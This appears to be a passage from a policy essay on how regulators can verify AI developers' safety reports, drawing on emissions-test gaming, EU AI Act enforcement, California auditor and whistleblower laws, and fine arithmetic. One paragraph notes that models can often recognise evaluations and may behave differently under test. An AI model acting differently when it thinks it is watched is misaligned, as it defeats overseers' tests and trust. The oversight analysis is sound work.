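The Gujarat auditors arranged their visits in advance, under both systems, so a plant could run its filters properly for the day. Eric Zou measured this kind of response in the United States in *Unwatched Pollution* (2021). Some American air monitors sample particles only once every six days, on a schedule the Environmental Protection Agency publishes beforehand. Using satellite data, which also cover the days between, Zou found that the air was significantly dirtier when the monitors were off. The average gap was small, at under 2 percent, but it was larger in areas at greater risk of breaking the federal standard. Local governments also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that officials were helping to manage the readings.

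An AI developer that knows when inspectors are coming could pause a risky internal use or put extra staff on monitoring for the week. The regulator can prevent most of this by requesting logs from dates it chooses only after they have passed. It should also look for an independent source of data comparable to Zou's satellite, such as a cloud provider's bills for a training cluster.

Volkswagen's cars could recognise an emissions test, so the company did not need to know the date of one. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars, two of them Volkswagens, and drove them on ordinary roads. The Volkswagens emitted up to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. The third car, a BMW, generally met the limit, so the instruments or the driving were unlikely to explain the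 Volkswagens' results.

Volkswagen told regulators that its cars' excess emissions had a technical cause, and recalled the cars to fix it. California tested the repaired cars and found that they still emitted too much. The company admitted the truth in September 2015, after regulators made clear they would not approve its next year's diesel models without an explanation. Its software detected laboratory tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and fully ran the pollution controls only during those tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The laboratory measurements were accurate, but the cars polluted more on the road.

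An AI auditor should run some tests through an ordinary customer account and compare the results with those from the access the developer provides for evaluation. It should also compare digital fingerprints of the weights to confirm that the model it tested is the model in use. These steps may not be enough, because a model can behave differently under test even if nobody programmed it to. Needham and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that leading models could often tell test conversations from real ones. Auditors therefore need records of what a model did in real use.

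### What the EU can demand

In the spring of 2026, European officials still depended on developers' goodwill to examine AI models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI had offered the European Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, while Anthropic had not yet given access to its Mythos model after four or five meetings.

Since 2 August, the Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to demand information and documents, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* notes that a firm can be fined just for refusing an information request.

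The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission can ask for a model's source code, its weights and the infrastructure that hosts it, and for every level of access the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. This power is valuable because a developer that can't see the test questions can't train its next model to pass them. But the developer still knows a test is coming, because the Commission has to send it a decision that sets out the access required and the deadline.

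The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. When it judges their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management and staff, and any contracts over at least the previous 12 months with that developer or any other. Because the Commission chooses the expert, the developer can't pick a lenient one. The regulation does not ban experts with recent contracts, and a ban might leave very few people to appoint. It also doesn't require anyone to repeat a sample of the experts' work, but the Commission could add this check without changing the law.

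In urgent cases, an apparent breach is enough for the Commission to take interim measures, including keeping a model off the EU market. A similar threat led Volkswagen to stop its denials.

The Commission first used its new powers in late August, when it sent out requests for information. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, had already reported them on the 26th, which fits Mätzler's date of 24 August. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, the Commission used one set, on safety and security, to ask developers how they prevent the theft of their models and monitor them after release, what access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with the evaluators' safety recommendations. The last question is a good one because a developer can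 commission an excellent evaluation and ignore it.

The other set of requests went to companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. Mondaq puts the number of these companies at more than 30. The Commission seems to have used that figure for all the requests together (Boursorama, *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*), so this set may have been smaller.

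The duty to publish these summaries began in August 2025, but for a year the Commission could not fine anyone for ignoring it. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, found no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI in March 2026. They judged four of the five summaries they reviewed from other developers adequate, including some from small open-source teams, so it was evidently possible to comply. Only models already on the market when the duty began have until August 2027. The large developers may have had legal objections to the Commission's template. Still, the research on targets would lead us to expect them not to publish while they could not be fined.

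By October the Commission was reviewing the replies to its requests for information, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), which points out that a request does not establish a breach. The Commission had not published a list of recipients, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* named OpenAI and Anthropic. Businesses that build products on other companies' models may also help the Commission. They see a model's behaviour every day and have a right to complain to the AI Office about its developer.

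### Who audits in the United States

Illinois will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. How much the state learns will depend heavily on whether the developer picks and pays the auditor.

California now regulates AI auditors but does not require developers to hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026, which Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes. Under AB 1405, anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law must register with the state from 2029. Auditors must keep their reports for at least ten years and may not review their own earlier work. They also may not assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, had material responsibility at the developer for the subject of the audit. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of state-approved "independent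 verification organizations". Developers have a reason to buy an audit because it may help limit their legal liability.

It also gives them a reason to prefer a lenient auditor. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all* (2026) reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator who wrote AB 1405, has pointed out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate. Her law bars an audit if any financial interest "would reasonably be expected to impair objectivity". Presumably an ordinary audit fee doesn't count, because otherwise the law would ban all paid audits. Gujarat's old system also had certified auditors, limits on long auditor-client relationships and the threat of losing a licence, and its auditors still falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as compliant. California's law has these same protections but lacks the changes that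 worked in Gujarat.

It could still add them. On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up both laws and asked a group of experts for further proposals. The order's options included placing verification organisations inside developers' offices, having them verify safety frameworks and risk assessments, and widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover events like the Hugging Face attack, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

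On 18 November, the experts recommended that the state set minimum safety standards, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and have the power to order an emergency shutdown, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). These proposals are not yet law. If the legislature takes up independent testing, the clause on who appoints and pays the tester deserves more attention than the list of tests.

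Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without outside verification, the state is likely to enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. Its publisher is a campaign group, but the record so far gives the argument some support. A watchdog based the two complaints about OpenAI's safety framework on public documents, and the Attorney General's office would have needed OpenAI's internal records to settle either.

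At the federal level there is only a voluntary accord. The Associated Press reported that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it on 29 September, and that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* says the executives endorsed self-regulation over government oversight. A company that dropped its auditor would not break any law by leaving the accord, though it could still face legal trouble for falsely telling customers it had been audited.

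### Carnegie's proposals and its authors' new jobs

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, published on 10 November, is the fullest guide so far to putting SB 53 into practice. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues do not think the law is enough. They want California to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that automate AI research. They also warn that early choices will shape how the state manages risk for years. These include which companies to cover, how much detail to expect in a safety framework and how to sort incident reports.

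The report's footnotes disclose that several contributors have since changed jobs. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the writers, is now at Anthropic. Dean Ball, the critic of compute thresholds, was on the advisory group and is now at OpenAI. Michael Chen, another writer, has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports. According to the footnotes, all three worked on the report before they moved.

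Nothing suggests that these moves changed the advice, and a developer would have little reason to want a call for more verification. The moves do show how few people understand both the technology and the law. A regulator will recruit from the same small group as the companies it checks, so it should decide in advance how long someone who leaves a developer must wait before auditing it, and whether an official who has handled a company's confidential reports can go straight to a competitor.

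### Staff who come forward

Employees can expose false reports that outside tests would miss. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against "covered employees" who disclose catastrophic risks and lets those employees sue on their own behalf, but nobody else can sue under the Act over a developer's failure to comply.

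However, the law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who runs a training cluster and notices that a stage is missing from the compute total may not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening the safeguards.

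California's general whistleblower law fills part of the gap, because it protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. But much of the relevant behaviour is lawful. If a developer rewrites its framework to avoid a safeguard, a member of the safety team may be able to report the danger under SB 53, while a colleague in another department would need to reasonably believe the change was illegal. A legislature could fix this by covering everyone who works on a model, including contractors.

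EU rules could expose informants in a different way. Under the European Commission's procedural regulation, people who voluntarily give the Commission documents agree that it may grant access to those documents during proceedings. The accused company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole file without redactions, though they must keep it confidential and the Commission can withhold a document in exceptional cases. A fair hearing requires something like this, but an employee whose document only five people saw would have reason to fear being identified. In November 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* asked for stronger protection for people who supply information under a companion set of rules for AI systems. The same change would be worth making to the rules for models.

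### What a false report costs

Economists usually model deterrence with a simple comparison. A firm complies if

p × F > G

Here p is the chance that somebody detects the violation, F is the penalty and G is the firm's gain from the violation. If a firm has a 20 percent chance of being caught and would pay $1 million, the expected penalty is $200,000, and any larger gain makes the violation profitable.

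SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The Business Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $40 billion. At that rate, OpenAI takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes. The EU's maximum penalty, 3% of revenue, would be $1.2 billion on the same figure, or about 11 days of revenue.

Suppose that reporting an incident honestly would delay a product and cost the developer $5 million.

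| | SB 53, one violation | EU maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | $1 million | $1.2 billion |
| Expected penalty if the chance of detection is 20 percent | $200,000 | $240 million |
| Chance of detection needed to outweigh a $5 million gain | Impossible, since even certain detection costs only $1 million | About 0.4 percent |

The EU figure is somewhat high, because the AI Act uses turnover in the preceding financial year, which for a fast-growing company is well below its current rate, and the Commission won't impose the maximum for every false answer. California's figure could be higher if a court found several violations. At a 20 percent chance of detection, the court would have to find more than 25 for the expected fine to exceed the $5 million gain. SB 53 doesn't specify whether a false sentence repeated in four documents is one violation or four, and how violations are counted could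 matter more than the $1 million ceiling.

The comparison also leaves out deterrents other than fines, such as lost customers, lawsuits and staff who refuse to take part. These may well be the main reasons developers comply with SB 53 now, but customers and courts can react to a lie only if somebody discovers it.

The expected cost of hiding a failure also limits how much a state can penalise a developer for admitting one. If hiding a failure has an expected cost of $200,000, a developer that considers only money will admit it only if doing so costs less than that. The penalty for a false report therefore has to be much larger than the penalty for a bad result.

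There are good objections to replacing expensive inspections with enormous fines. The usual starting point for the idea is Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), since raising a fine costs the state much less than raising the chance of detection. But George Stigler pointed out in 1970 that if small offences carry the same penalty as large ones, an offender has no reason to stop at a small one. A developer facing ruin for a late report would have nothing more to lose by filing a false one.

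Very high fines can also reduce the chance of detection. A company with billions at stake will have lawyers edit every incident report and may discourage engineers from writing down their doubts. If doubling the fine halves the chance of detection, the expected penalty stays the same and the regulator has less information. Officials may also hesitate to impose a fine that looks out of proportion, and a company that can afford years of litigation will fight it.

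Unclear rules make the problem worse. In February, OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about a sentence that OpenAI called ambiguous. A billion-dollar fine for losing such an argument would punish poor drafting more than dishonesty. Other developers might respond by reporting every trivial event, which would make the serious ones harder to find.

These are strong arguments against heavy fines for honest mistakes, but they don't justify capping fines for deliberate lies at 13 minutes of revenue. A better law would tie the maximum fine for knowingly false statements to revenue, keep penalties low for late or mistaken reports that the developer corrects on its own, and fund better detection. It could also let the regulator delay a release until the developer answers truthfully. A delay would cost a large developer far more than California's fine, and it would end as soon as the developer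 cooperated.

### The November complaint against five developers

Some campaigners have gone to court instead of waiting for regulators. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that on 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new AI models. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* is based on a California statute that prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

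The groups argue that the companies' practices create a public nuisance, meaning harm to public health or to the public's use of property, according to the Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. They cite past intrusions by AI agents and the risk of much worse. Private claimants under this statute must have lost money or property, so the groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, as long as the spending was separate from the cost of the lawsuit.

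Neither the complaint's introduction nor the press reports mention SB 53, so the case should not be treated as a test of that law. Claimants can often use the unfair-competition statute to enforce another law that gives them no right to sue. If somebody tried this with a false report under SB 53, the developer would probably reply that the legislature left enforcement to the Attorney General. The state could still allow such claims. They would make false reports more likely to be detected without requiring more state inspectors, but they would also encourage weak lawsuits.

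Meta declined to comment when the groups filed the complaint, and the other companies did not immediately respond. There appears to have been no ruling by early December. A court may find it hard to halt a whole industry's research over harm that mostly hasn't happened. A narrower request is further along in Florida, where the state asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in mid-November. OpenAI replied that it had paused training its most capable models and wanted rules for the whole industry.

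Much of the groups' evidence comes from the companies' own warnings. The groups quote a 10 November filing for Anthropic's planned share sale, in which the company warns that a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover. Executives may speak more guardedly if complaints keep quoting them. But a company selling shares can't easily leave a serious risk out of its prospectus, because investors can sue if the prospectus is misleading. An official reading a developer's risk summary should ask about any danger that the developer discloses only in its prospectus.
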